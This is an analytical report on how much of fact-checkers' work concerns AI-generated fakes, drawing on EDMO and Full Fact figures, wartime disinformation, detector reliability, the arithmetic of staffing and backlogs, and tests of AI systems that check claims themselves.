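| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% | 1,352 |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% | 1,151 |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% | 1,290 |

Each of the three months from 2025 set a record. In *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025), EDMO linked the rise to the AI tools that companies had launched that year and expected it to continue. The share kept rising for a few months and reached 20% in January 2026. It slipped to about 17% in February and returned to 20% in March, when the United States and Israel were at war with Iran.

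By May the share had fallen to about 11%. It rose to 15% in June, which EDMO's *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026) says was probably due to a craze for AI-made, often sexualised clips of fans at the men's football World Cup. It dropped again in August and returned to 15% in September, according to EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026).

AI's share of fact-checks can rise without any increase in AI fakes. EDMO's members published 210 AI fact-checks in both October 2025 and June 2026, but the share rose from 12% to 15% because they published 361 fewer fact-checks overall. Responding organisations averaged 6.6 AI fact-checks each in both October and December, while their total output fell from about 54 articles each to 42. In September 2026 they averaged 6.7 AI fact-checks each.

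These averages are rough because different organisations reply in different months. The average member seems to have checked about as many AI fakes in September 2026 as a year earlier, but more for part of the time in between. In March 2026, for example, the average was 9.9.

### Why other counts come out higher

Full Fact reported in October 2026 that nearly a quarter of everything it checks is now AI-generated false content (*What's the harm?*, 2026), a larger share than EDMO reported. The monthly number of fact-checks in which Full Fact's staff suspected AI rose from four in November 2024 to at least 27 in October 2025, according to *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025), though the charity warned that it had not measured this rigorously.

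Full Fact's figure and EDMO's can both be right because EDMO's is an average. If 35 organisations each published the same number of fact-checks, and ten devoted 25% of theirs to AI while the rest devoted 11%, the combined share would be 15%. An organisation that spends its time on viral posts will see far more AI fakes than one that mainly checks politicians' speeches. Meta has paid Full Fact to check social media content, which may push up its AI share.

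A third figure shows how much AI's share depends on the sample. ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) classified 379 fact-checked claims from around the world in May 2026 and found AI in 94 of them, or 25%. EDMO's share for the same month was about 11%. ImageWhisperer's sample had shrunk from 867 claims the month before, and the number of AI claims in it had dropped by 68%, so AI's share had fallen from about a third. Because the sample changes so much from month to month, it is a poor guide to the trend.

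Ferreira (2026), in *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns*, reports that researchers at the Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa analysed 1,294 fact-checks in at least ten languages, which they found through Google's search tool for fact-checks. All of them appear to concern AI, so we can't calculate AI's share of fact-checking from this study. Fact-checkers published 160 of these articles in 2023, 578 in 2025 and another 205 by March 2026. According to the study, 81.2% of the cases date from 2024 or later, which implies about 270 for 2024, so the number roughly doubled in 2025.

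If the pace of early 2026 continued, there would be about 820 cases by the end of the year, but that forecast is probably too high, since EDMO's share peaked in the same months. Some of the earlier growth may reflect fact-checkers learning to recognise AI, or mentioning it more often once readers had heard of it. Of the cases Lupa found, 427 were in English, 198 in Spanish and 111 in Portuguese. English-speaking countries may have more AI fakes, or more fact-checkers whose work Google indexes.

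### What a share of fact-checks leaves out

Even a perfect count of fact-checks would not give AI's share of all false claims, because fact-checkers do not pick claims at random. Suppose 1,000 false claims are circulating and AI played a part in 100 of them. If a team checks 10 of the AI claims and 40 of the other 900, AI's share of its fact-checks is 20%, twice its 10% share of all the false claims. A team that rarely checks viral videos could instead end up below 10%.

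Fact-checkers also have to recognize that a fake was made with AI before they can count it as one. A synthetic video may contain a hand with six fingers or a street sign in no known alphabet, but a false article written by a chatbot can look much like one written by a person. Counts of AI fakes therefore probably consist mostly of pictures and video, and leave out a good deal of text.

The share of fact-checks about a topic also can't show whether the total number of false claims is growing, because fact-checkers have limited staff time. If the number of false claims in Europe doubled and the mix of topics and AI use stayed the same, EDMO's members would publish about as many fact-checks as before, with the same share about AI.

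### The Iran wars of 2025 and 2026

The clearest surges came with two wars. Israel and Iran fought for 12 days in June 2025, and EDMO's members devoted 212 fact-checks, 14% of that month's total, to the conflict. According to EDMO's *Israel-Iran war* (2025), AI-made videos of the war circulated more widely than any other false content its members recorded in June. The videos showed Ben Gurion airport in ruins, destroyed streets in Tel Aviv and Haifa, and an explosion at Evin prison in Tehran.

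EDMO could not say for certain why AI featured so heavily, but it pointed to cheap tools for making realistic video and a shortage of genuine pictures. The shortage was partly because Israel had asked people not to publish images of areas hit by missiles. In earlier wars, people had filled such gaps mainly with footage from other places and times. They still did so in June 2025, and some used video game footage, including a clip that supposedly showed an Israeli F-35 being shot down.

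The second war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Four days later, Chopra (2026) reported for AFP on the same mixture of recycled images, video-game footage and AI-made combat scenes. AFP's fact-checkers had already debunked a series of old videos that pro-Iranian accounts posted to exaggerate the damage from Iran's missiles.

In March, EDMO's members published 665 fact-checks about the war, 39% of their output and more than three times the number for June 2025. AI-made images showed an Israeli battalion surrendering to Hezbollah and Iranian officials fleeing in women's clothes. Some people also dismissed genuine footage of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as AI-made.

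Still, at most about half of the fact-checks about the war dealt with AI fakes. The 338 AI fact-checks in March covered all subjects, including deepfakes of the Hungarian opposition leader Péter Magyar. Even if all 338 had been about Iran, the other 327 war fact-checks, or 49%, would have dealt with something other than AI fakes. Since some were not about Iran, the non-AI share must have been higher.

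Much of that remainder was old material with a new caption. Old photographs circulated as scenes of destruction in Tel Aviv, Dubai and Riyadh. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, lists in its *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* (2026) a video and a photograph that supposedly showed Iranian missiles hitting the American aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. Both had been online before the war started. Somebody had also added writing to an old picture of a missile, which doesn't require generative AI. Other false claims had no picture. After a drone struck a British air base in Cyprus, posts on X claimed without evidence that Israel had staged the attack.

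The war also produced a rare estimate of how much synthetic content people made and how often it was viewed. Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) reports more than 37,000 pieces of AI-generated or manipulated content from pro-Iranian accounts in the first week, with over 145 million views, about 72% of them on TikTok. The estimate covers only one side, and Cyabra has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells tools for detecting disinformation.

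If the total is accurate, it averages about 3,900 views per item. Online audiences are usually very uneven, so a handful of items probably had millions of views and most had far fewer. TikTok accounted for roughly 104 million views in a week, on a platform with more than a billion users.

Lahiri (2026) reported for Euronews that NewsGuard had found only 18 false claims from Iran about the war by 6 March, some of them backed by old or manipulated images. The figure is far below 37,000 because NewsGuard counted distinct claims, while Cyabra counted individual posts and clips. Hundreds of videos can support the single claim that Iranian missiles have flattened Tel Aviv. Fact-checkers can deal with that claim without examining every video, but someone who has seen a particular video may want to know whether it is real.

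Money drove part of the surge. According to EDMO's *AI (and Μore) Shaping Gulf War Perceptions in Europe* (2026), many accounts that posted AI war scenes backed neither side and wanted the income that platforms pay for popular posts. On 3 March Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that users who posted AI videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they were made with AI would lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days. Experts doubted that the penalty would solve the problem.

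### How much of it could do harm?

A fake AI clip of a dog rescuing a baby may be very popular, but believing it harms few people. Researchers from Full Fact and the University of Westminster tried to separate such material from the dangerous kind in Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*. They collected 112 pieces of false content that AI had generated or altered, including videos, audio, images and chatbots' answers. People in Britain saw them tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026.

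The researchers first considered what a person who believed each item would think. They judged that 94 of the 112 (84%) would leave a substantially false impression, while the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. They then used a model of how false information causes harm to judge whether the item could lead to a specific consequence, such as a riot, a financial loss or a decision that damages someone's health:

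| Potential to cause or contribute to specific harm | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 46 | 41% |
| None or very limited | 66 | 59% |

At least 48 items were seriously misleading but had little or no potential for specific harm. The researchers identified 39 possible harms to most or all of society, including unrest and changes in attitudes to climate policy. Another ten threatened a particular group, such as Jews, Muslims, trans people or police officers. Eight could affect individuals in general, for instance through a scam, and one could affect a specific person.

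The researchers describe their dataset as a snapshot, not an exhaustive sample. If they tended to pick striking examples, the share for all AI fakes in Britain would be lower than 41%. The figure also measures potential harm, so an AI video that might contribute to a riot counts even if nobody rioted. Some of the eight fields of harm, such as shifts in political attitudes over years, would be very hard to trace to a single video.

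A rising share of AI fact-checks can therefore overstate the danger. June 2026 and October 2025 produced the same number of AI fact-checks, but June's included many about World Cup fan videos. Fact-checkers who wanted to prevent the most harm could reasonably skip most of those videos and use the time to check a fake doctor or a fabricated call to riot.

### Does more supply mean more harm?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. People already had access to far more false content than they could read, and a small minority who sought it out did most of the reading. Producing more would do little unless people also wanted more or had more time for it. Improving its quality would not matter much either, since anyone could already fake a photograph with ordinary software, and cruder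 methods such as a false caption worked well enough.

They also doubted that AI would make false messages much more persuasive by tailoring them to individuals, because a tailored message still has to reach its target and change their mind. Reliable news organisations could also use the same tools.

During Britain's 2024 general election, Press Gazette found that politicians' claims kept fact-checkers busier than AI fakes did. Two of Full Fact's most popular fact-checks concerned a Conservative claim that Labour would raise taxes by £2,000 per household and a Labour claim that Conservative plans would add £4,800 to mortgages. Full Fact also examined altered pictures of the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, but they were not made with AI.

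Figures for 2025 and 2026 have made part of that picture out of date. Even in May 2026, a quiet month, AI's share of EDMO's fact-checks was slightly higher than the "record" of June 2025. AI fakes have also reached large audiences. In October 2025, AI accounted for only 12% of fact-checks but for three of the four false stories that EDMO's members judged most widespread: scenes of Hurricane Melissa, videos of the theft at the Louvre, and a picture of Ukraine's president in platform shoes. In September 2026, only one of the five most widespread stories, about floods in Nepal and Tibet, was plainly AI-made, and another combined AI with misleading material.

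But audiences were already looking for pictures of a hurricane, a famous robbery or a war. The share fell by almost half between March and May 2026, when it should have kept rising as the tools improved if supply were the main force. Demand explains the fall better, as Simon and his co-authors would expect.

Major news events don't always raise AI's share of fact-checks. In August 2026, a migration crisis in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, pushed immigration to about 22% of EDMO's fact-checks, and AI's share dropped. EDMO doesn't explain the drop, but real pictures of migrants may have been easier to find than real pictures of bombed Iranian bases.

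Hungary is a good example of why distribution matters more than production. After the authorities seized a shipment of Ukrainian cash and gold in 2026, the government spread false claims of money laundering involving the opposition. AI images on social media then exaggerated the size of the haul. The images made the story more vivid, but the government could have reached the public without them. Meanwhile, a Russian operation known as Matryoshka circulated fabricated videos about the Hungarian campaign, but EDMO assessed in March that few people seemed to be seeing them.

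The reuse of old footage also supports the sceptics. Propagandists kept reusing pictures from other wars throughout March, even though free video generators were available. They would have had little reason to do so if convincing fakes had a great advantage. Full Fact's annual report (2026) similarly warns that people mislead more often with genuine information than with outright fabrication, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026). Crime, immigration and the economy were among the subjects most affected. People can mislead with genuine information without using AI, for example by quoting a true crime figure without its context.

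The argument from demand is weakest where the victim never went looking for false content. A scammer can buy an advertisement that puts a fake in front of people reading the news. In June 2025, EDMO's members in Latvia found deepfakes that imitated public television and showed well-known doctors saying that COVID-19 vaccines had killed people. Making such a clip once required actors or skilled editors, but one person can now produce dozens and see which ones work.

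Supply can also matter in a war, because real footage is scarce when people most want it. Old footage of an explosion might pass for one in Tel Aviv, but no archive will contain an Israeli battalion surrendering to Hezbollah. Anyone can now make that scene with a video generator within minutes. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026) makes the related point that AI lets organised campaigns, including Russian war propaganda, produce convincing fakes quickly and at low cost.

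These figures can't show whether AI fakes have added to the false content people see or have mostly replaced older kinds. EDMO's non-AI fact-checks numbered 1,355 in June 2025 and 1,352 in March 2026, while AI fact-checks more than doubled. This suggests an addition, but three more organisations replied in March, and fact-checkers may have worked longer hours during a war. A proper test would need the total views of false posts over several years, and only the platforms hold that data.

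A new AI clip makes more work for fact-checkers even if it only replaces an old one. They can often expose a recycled video by finding the earlier post, as NewsGuard did with the pictures of the aircraft carrier. A newly generated video has no earlier original, so they have to look for errors in it, compare it with real places or establish that the event never happened.

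## Can human fact-checkers work fast enough?

A fact-checker can deal with one AI-made video in less than a day. But fact-checking organisations publish a limited number of articles a month, and false claims can arrive faster than that. When they do, how well the organisations cope depends mostly on which claims they choose not to check.

### Checking one fake video

On 5 October 2026, an account on X posted a video of a large ship disappearing under a giant wave, and marvelled that people had once crossed this ocean with medieval technology. Sarah Thompson debunked the video three days later in Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows A Ship Swamped By A Massive Wave* (2026). Lead Stories is an American fact-checking site. Her article links to copies of the web pages behind it in the Internet Archive, which records when somebody saved each one. All six copies date from the day of publication:

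| Time (UTC), 8 October | Page saved |
|---|---|
| 15:05 | Sightengine, an AI detection tool |
| 15:07 | Hive Moderation, another detection tool |
| 15:21 | The post on X |
| 16:17 | Sightengine's list of the AI generators it covers |
| 16:21 | Results of an image search with Google Lens |
| 16:26 | A copy of the video on Instagram, from March |

The first and last copies were saved 81 minutes apart. The whole job probably took longer, since the writing and editing left no timestamps. But Thompson may have been doing something else during the 56 minutes when nobody saved a page.

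Running the detectors was probably the quickest step. Hive Moderation rated the video 81.1% likely to be AI-generated and suggested that it came from Seedance 2, a video generator made by the Chinese company ByteDance. Sightengine, given only a still image from the video, put the likelihood at 99%.

The search for earlier copies produced the most useful evidence. Google Lens led to an Instagram post of 14 March from an account about AI and innovation. The post carried an AI label, and its caption described the footage as AI-generated. The caption also mentioned about 8.9 million views within a day, which suggests the clip was already popular elsewhere. Lead Stories never found out who made the clip. It published its fact-check three days after the post on X, but 208 days after the Instagram copy.

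Some checks include a search for a watermark. The best known is SynthID, an invisible pattern that Google's AI models add to their pictures and videos and that Google's software can detect. Thompson's article doesn't mention this step. If Hive was right about ByteDance, a SynthID test would probably have found nothing.

The fact-checker then writes up the result with screenshots and links, and an editor reviews it. A faster detector would do little to shorten this process. If the whole job took three hours, including ten minutes for the detectors, an instant detector would save less than 6% of the time.

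Other videos take more work. In *Viral video of distressed cruise ship*, the Australian news agency AAP examined a compilation of ship scenes. One clip came from a storm off Florida in 2023, and two showed a ship stranded near Norway in 2019. At least three others had signs of AI generation, such as passengers standing easily on a steeply tilting deck. AAP had to trace or examine each clip separately. Fact-checkers may also need to wait for outside experts. Full Fact got opinions from a cybersecurity company and a university researcher on clips that supposedly showed floods in Texas.

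### Why detectors and watermarks are not proof

A detector estimates how closely a file resembles the synthetic media it was trained on, and different tools can give quite different estimates. Sightengine was more confident than Hive about the ship, but Hive was more confident about a video of a giant worm rising behind a cruise ship. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Giant Sea Worm Emerging Behind Cruise Ship Is AI-Generated* (2026) reports scores of 99.9% from Hive and 78% from Sightengine for the worm video.

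To interpret the tool's score of 81.1%, a fact-checker needs to know how often it misses fakes and how often it wrongly flags genuine footage of the same kind. The score does not mean that the tool is right 81.1% of the time. Lead Stories' article on the ship gives neither error rate. Both rates can change when a company releases a new generator, or when repeated reposting compresses a clip so much that it loses the traces a detector relies on.

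Suppose a detector flags 95% of AI-made videos and, by mistake, 5% of genuine ones. If a share *p* of the videos a team examines are AI-made, the chance that a flagged video really is AI-made is 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)):

| Share of examined videos that are AI-made | Chance that a flagged video is AI-made |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 50% |

The same detector result is strong evidence about a video from an account full of AI clips but weak evidence about one from a local television station. A second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. In the bottom row, flags from two such tools would raise the chance from 50% to 95%. The increase would be much smaller if both tools tended to misjudge blurry footage of storm waves.

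A SynthID watermark is good evidence that one of Google's AI tools produced or altered a file, though somebody might have used the tool only to sharpen a genuine photograph. Not finding one is weak evidence that a picture is real, since another company's generator could have made it.

Platforms' labels have similar limits, because a user can put an AI label on genuine footage or leave it off a fake. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows 'Powerful Waves' Hitting Gordon's Bay, South Africa* (2026) relies mainly on an earlier TikTok copy with the platform's AI label. Lead Stories also looked for news reports of such waves and found none from established outlets. Waves that size would have made the news, so both findings together are much stronger evidence than the label alone.

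### The people who do the work

Ryan's census counted 437 active fact-checking projects on 1 June 2026, down from 464 in 2024 and 441 at the end of 2025. They worked in 116 countries and 70 languages. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped publishing, the first time in the census that closures outnumbered openings by three to one. *The Washington Post* gave up its Fact Checker column after its long-time writer, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, closed after it lost its income from Meta and TikTok.

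The number of fact-checking projects has fallen only about 6% since 2024, but that count doesn't measure how many people work in them. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 61.7% of organisations had ten or fewer full-time employees in 2025, and 35.5% had five or fewer. The share of organisations adding full-time staff fell from 42.6% in 2024 to 23.4% in 2025, while the share cutting them rose from 14.9% to 38.3%.

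Funding problems explain much of this. Revenue fell at 45.3% of organisations in 2025, and 76% described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis. Grants supplied an average of 46.2% of revenue. Meta's fact-checking programme supplied 34.3%, down from 45.5% a year earlier, and TikTok's share fell from 11.9% to 5.1%. More than half of the organisations got at least half of their income from a single source.

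Meta could do further damage by ending its fact-checking programme in other countries, as it did in the United States. Of the 85 organisations that reported how much they relied on the programme, 32 (37.7%) received more than half of their revenue from it. Few could replace that money quickly. Grants are not much safer, since the end of funding from USAID, the American foreign aid agency, reduced media spending in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe.

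### How much they publish

The 35 EDMO members that reported for September 2026 published 1,525 fact-checks, an average of almost 44 each. That is about 1.5 a day, or two for every working day in the month. EDMO's other monthly reports, including EDMO's *Extremist Forces Keep Flooding Europe with Disinformation* (2025) and EDMO's *Rapport mensuel n° 57* (2026), give similar rates:

| Month | Organisations | Fact-checks | Per organisation per day |
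|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 31 | 1,517 | 1.6 |
| October 2025 | 32 | 1,722 | 1.7 |
| February 2026 | 32 | 1,253 | 1.4 |
| March 2026 | 34 | 1,690 | 1.6 |
| September 2026 | 35 | 1,525 | 1.5 |

Different members reply each month, so small changes in the rate mean little. Even so, the Iran war in March 2026 raised it only to 1.6, which suggests that teams have little spare capacity for a crisis.

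If a team of ten published 44 fact-checks a month, each person would account for about one a week. That is slower than Thompson's work on the ship video, but political claims can take days to check, and staff have other duties. Two-thirds of the organisations in the network's survey run media literacy programmes, and more than half started or expanded short-video production in 2025.

*FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) compiles 118,112 English-language fact-checks that 39 organisations had published since 1995. The fastest organisation averaged one every 66 minutes, or about 22 a day, and the slowest averaged one every 19 days. The organisations ranged in size from one author to 889, and the average length of their articles ranged from 214 words to 1,779.

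About 81% of the articles in the dataset name an author. The 1,953 named authors wrote an average of roughly 49 articles each over their entire time in the dataset. The most prolific wrote 4,416. No author's record spans more than 9,432 days, so this person must have averaged at least one fact-check about every two days, including weekends. A specialist can evidently keep up that pace for years, but few people in the data came close.

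If all 437 projects published 1.5 fact-checks a day, the world's output would be about 650 a day. The true number is probably lower, because EDMO's members include large news agencies such as AFP. Cunliffe-Jones estimates that there are hundreds of thousands of false claims a day, or at least 200,000. Checking 650 of 200,000 claims would cover about 0.3% of them, and doubling every team's speed would raise that to 0.7%.

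### What happens when claims arrive too fast

A fact-checking team can skip the many false claims that are trivial, but the same arithmetic applies to those it thinks worth checking.

Suppose a team checks 1.5 claims a day while two worth checking arrive. The backlog grows by half a claim a day, reaching 15 after a month and about 180 after a year. If the team works in order of arrival, the newest claim will then wait 120 days. The backlog will keep growing because a long queue doesn't slow new arrivals. Hiring enough people after a year to check two claims a day would hold the backlog at about 180, while checking 2.5 a day would clear it in another year.

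Delays start before the team reaches its limit. Claims don't arrive evenly, and some take far longer to check than others, so a team that could keep up on average still falls behind in a bad week. In the standard mathematical model of a queue with one server and random arrivals, a claim spends an average of 1 / (*c* − *a*) days between arriving and leaving, where *c* is the number of claims the team can clear in a day and *a* is the number that arrive. For a team that can clear 1.5 a day:

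| Claims arriving per day | Average time from arrival to fact-check |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 days |
| 1.25 | 4 days |
| 1.4 | 10 days |
| 1.45 | 20 days |
| 1.5 or more | Grows without limit |

A rise from 1.0 to 1.4 claims a day makes the average wait five times as long. The last few claims add the most delay, so a team can respond much faster by turning away a modest number of claims.

In practice, fact-checkers drop old claims and check newer ones, because hardly anyone wants an article about a four-month-old rumour. The dropped claims go unchecked instead of waiting in a backlog. If two claims worth checking arrive each day and a team can check 1.5, it covers at most 75% of them, and if 15 arrive, it covers at most 10%.

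If fact-checkers' total output is fixed, checking more AI-made content also means checking less of everything else. The average EDMO member published about 44 fact-checks in September 2026, about seven of them on AI-made content. If that number doubled to 14 and the total stayed at 44, the number on other subjects would fall from 37 to 30. The missing articles could be about hospital waiting times or a minister's figures, and readers would not know they had missed them.

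If a political fact-check takes eight hours and checking an AI video takes two, a team that drops one political claim can check four videos instead. It would then publish three more articles in total while covering less politics. The total number of fact-checks can therefore stay flat or rise even when a team does less of the slower work.

It is hard to tell how much of this displacement has already happened. EDMO's members kept up their other fact-checks during the AI surge of March 2026. In the network's survey, the share of organisations covering climate science fell from 75.2% in 2024 to 55.5% in 2025, and the shares covering each of the other listed topics fell too. According to the survey's report, it is unclear whether teams were doing less overall or deliberately narrowing their scope. Many organisations also cut staff that year, so AI fakes may not have caused the decline.

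### Choosing a few claims

The best reply to this arithmetic is that some false claims get much more attention than others. If 1,000 false claims are circulating, and the second most popular gets half the views of the first, the third gets a third, and so on, then the top ten account for 39% of all views and the top 100 for 69%. Ten claims picked at random would account for 1% of views on average. The gain depends on how unevenly views are actually distributed, but a team that picks the most popular claims can cover a much larger share of views than of claims.

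A few AI fakes seem to get most of the views. The fakes in the study by Full Fact and the University of Westminster averaged at least 180,000 views each in Britain, while the pro-Iranian AI content that Cyabra counted averaged about 3,900. The comparison is rough, because the two sets come from different places and periods and the first includes only selected fakes.

A team can also choose claims by the harm they could do. Cunliffe-Jones developed a method for this and tested it with staff from Africa Check, AFP and Full Fact. The trial found that the method helps fact-checkers identify claims that could cause harm, according to *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims* from CAMRI, the University of Westminster's media research institute. An independent trial would be more convincing, since he developed the method himself.

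Fact-checkers could free some time by skipping harmless fakes, but not much. In the Full Fact and Westminster study, 59% of the AI fakes had little or no potential to cause specific harm. An average EDMO member publishes about 44 fact-checks a month, about seven of them on AI content. If the same share of those seven were harmless, skipping them would make room for about four other fact-checks. An organisation like Full Fact, where AI makes up nearly a quarter of fact-checks, could free about one slot in seven.

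Repetition also helps fact-checkers keep up. Many new posts repeat a claim that somebody has already checked, which is why one article can support well over a hundred of Meta's labels. Fact-checkers can also reuse their own work. For Full Fact's *Footage showing tsunami engulfing Russian towns is AI-generated*, staff recognised clips supposedly showing floods in Texas that they had checked a month earlier, so they already had experts' opinions on them. In *PNG social media account sharing fake tsunami footage made with AI*, AAP likewise found that a new montage, posted by an account in Papua New Guinea after an earthquake in Japan, included a clip it had already debunked.

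Fact-checkers could save some time by not duplicating each other's work, though probably not much. Altuncu and colleagues found 7,327 fact-checks covering 2,977 claims that more than one organisation had checked. If one article per claim would have been enough, 4,350 of these fact-checks, or 3.7% of the dataset, were unnecessary. The matching method missed some overlaps, and in another dataset, covering 95 languages, 10.26% of claims had more than one fact-check. Many of those repeats were probably useful, because readers need fact-checks in a language they understand.

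Fact-checkers can also save time by writing less. Ryan reports that several local American newsrooms have begun publishing "fact briefs", which give a yes or no answer to a factual question. But the effect of a short answer may wear off sooner than that of a detailed correction.

### When choosing fails

Checking the most-viewed claims first works badly at the start of a news event, because nobody yet knows which claims will spread. A team that waits for a video to reach a million views will check the right video, but many of its viewers will have stopped following the story before the fact-check appears.

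Evidence is also scarce at that point. A day after Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025, the true extent of the damage was still unknown, according to EBU Spotlight's *Deluge of AI-generated and old content masks true impact of Hurricane Melissa*. EBU Spotlight is a verification service of the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Forecasters had seen the storm coming, so people who wanted views had plenty of time to make fakes. Lead Stories could treat the lack of news reports as evidence against the sea worm, but in the first hours after a hurricane a genuine video may show a street that no reporter has reached.

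A burst of claims also has lasting effects. Suppose a team can clear 1.5 claims a day and normally receives one. A disaster brings ten a day for three days, and the team clears four or five of the 30. When arrivals return to normal, the team can clear only half a claim a day from the backlog. Finishing it would take 51 days, so the team will drop most of those claims instead.

Private messages are even harder, because WhatsApp doesn't show fact-checkers view counts. Fact-checkers can count how many people forward a message to a tipline, but 50 reports might come from a rumour with 500 readers or one with 500,000. People who believe a message have little reason to report it, so tiplines may receive the fewest reports about the most convincing rumours.

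Speakers of small languages lose out if teams rank claims by total audience. A false claim seen by 100,000 people in a country of 1.3 million has reached almost 8% of the population, but it would rank below one seen by a million Americans, who make up 0.3% of the United States. Local fact-checkers would get the priorities right, but the projects in the census work in only 70 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. At the end of 2025, the United States had 61 of the 441 projects, and the other countries on the list had an average of about three each. Where a language has only one or two small teams, the loss of a single grant can end most of the checking in it.

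Choosing which claims to check also fails when a false idea arrives in many versions, each with a modest audience. If 1,000 variants get 5,000 views each, they total five million views, but checking ten of them covers only 1% of those views. Generative AI makes this pattern easy to produce, because a user can request another sinking ship with no more effort than the first.

Ship videos already look a little like this. In November 2025, Lead Stories debunked a video of a rogue wave hitting a cruise ship called "Venessa" (Tereszcuk, 2025, *FAKE Video Shows Pacific Ocean 'Rogue Wave' Hitting the Deck*). In March 2026, it debunked one of a container ship rolling over in front of a crowd (Lead Stories, 2026, *Video Of Massive Container Ship Capsizing Is NOT Real*). Each video needed its own article, although neither claim was likely to hurt anyone.

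Lead Stories has tried covering a whole group of similar videos at once with articles it calls prebunks. Its *AI Cruise Ship Disaster Videos Show A Leaky Version Of The Truth* (2026), from July, lists the hashtags such videos carry and explains how to recognise them. Its *AI-Generated Videos Of Ships Encountering Whales Are Digital Fisherman's Tales* (2026) does something similar for whale videos. Thompson wrote the whale article, and six days later she was checking the video of the ship and the giant wave. A general guide can prepare people for the next fake, but someone searching for a particular video still wants to know whether it is real.

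## Can AI do the checking?

AI systems can now do every step of a fact-check, and they take minutes where a person takes hours. How much to rely on the result depends mainly on the claim. When good evidence is already online, especially a published fact-check, the best systems usually find it and report it correctly. They do worse on new claims about breaking news, and their wrong answers are written as fluently as their correct ones.

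### From claim to draft

Automated fact-checking usually has five steps. Software spots a claim worth checking, looks for an existing fact-check of it, retrieves evidence, reaches a verdict and drafts the text.

Language models work well for picking out checkable claims, such as Trump's statement about American oil production, from large numbers of transcripts and articles. Full Fact's software scans a third of a million sentences every weekday from newspapers, broadcasts, social media and parliamentary records, according to News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact-checking with AI*. The charity has 15 journalists to write its fact-checks, so there are about 22,000 sentences a day for each. Better claim-spotting can stop a team from missing an important claim, but it doesn't raise coverage by itself.

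Claim matching saves more work, because so many claims are repeats. A matching tool converts each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and then looks for close pairs. Full Fact began developing its tool in 2019 and expanded its use before Britain's 2024 general election, as PoliticsHome's *New AI Tool Lets You Test Whether Politicians Repeat False Claims* reported. Matching can go wrong because a small difference in wording can reverse the verdict. Trump's claim about "oil" was true on the broadest count, but the same sentence with "crude oil" would be false, and the two sentences would get nearly identical lists.

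Retrieving evidence has the largest effect on accuracy. Matthew DeVerna, a researcher at Stanford, led a test of 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The models had to pick the right rating out of PolitiFact's six. The researchers scored them with macro F1, a measure of how well a model finds the claims that deserve each rating without giving that rating to others. It counts rare ratings as heavily as common ones. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.17 if all six ratings were equally common.

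Models that relied on their training scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Accuracy was still poor to moderate with web search and step-by-step reasoning. *Large language models require curated context for reliable political fact-checking* reports that scores rose by an average of 233% when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles. An increase of that size would raise a score from 0.27 to 0.90.

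The low scores understate how close some answers were, because a model that chose "Half True" for a "Mostly True" claim earned nothing. The high scores make the models look better at fact-checking than the test showed, since a model given the summaries only had to find the article about the claim and repeat its conclusion. The test could not show whether a model would do what Jacobson did for the oil claim, such as asking the White House for its evidence and interviewing an analyst.

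Another problem with tests on old claims is that a model may have read the published fact-checks during training. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) built *VeriTaS*, a test on claims with pictures and video. It gets new claims every quarter, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers.

A system also has to decide what a claim means before it can reach a verdict. It could retrieve all three federal figures on oil and still have to choose which one Trump's listeners had in mind. PolitiFact made that choice and explained it, and an automated rating without an explanation would be much less useful.

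Language models draft text easily, but what they write can depart from its sources. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabrications. At that rate, an editor still has to open every link in an AI-written draft.

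### Eighty-two photos overnight

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, recently tested an AI agent on all five steps at once. An agent is a system that works through a long task without supervision. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (23 November 2026), he describes tuning his agent on a couple of hundred examples, then giving it 82 photos from X, some authentic and some fake. He left it running overnight, and it was finishing the next morning.

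One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also spotted green Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind the boy. The game's maker had announced the Xbox edition for June 2005, so no shop could have stocked it in 2004.

Another picture showed the actor John Cena in a red floral dress. The agent traced it to a photograph from a Melbourne film set, published in February 2023, in which he wears a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. The paper in his hand, a truck's taillight and the pattern on a wall were the same in both pictures, so somebody had altered the clothes.

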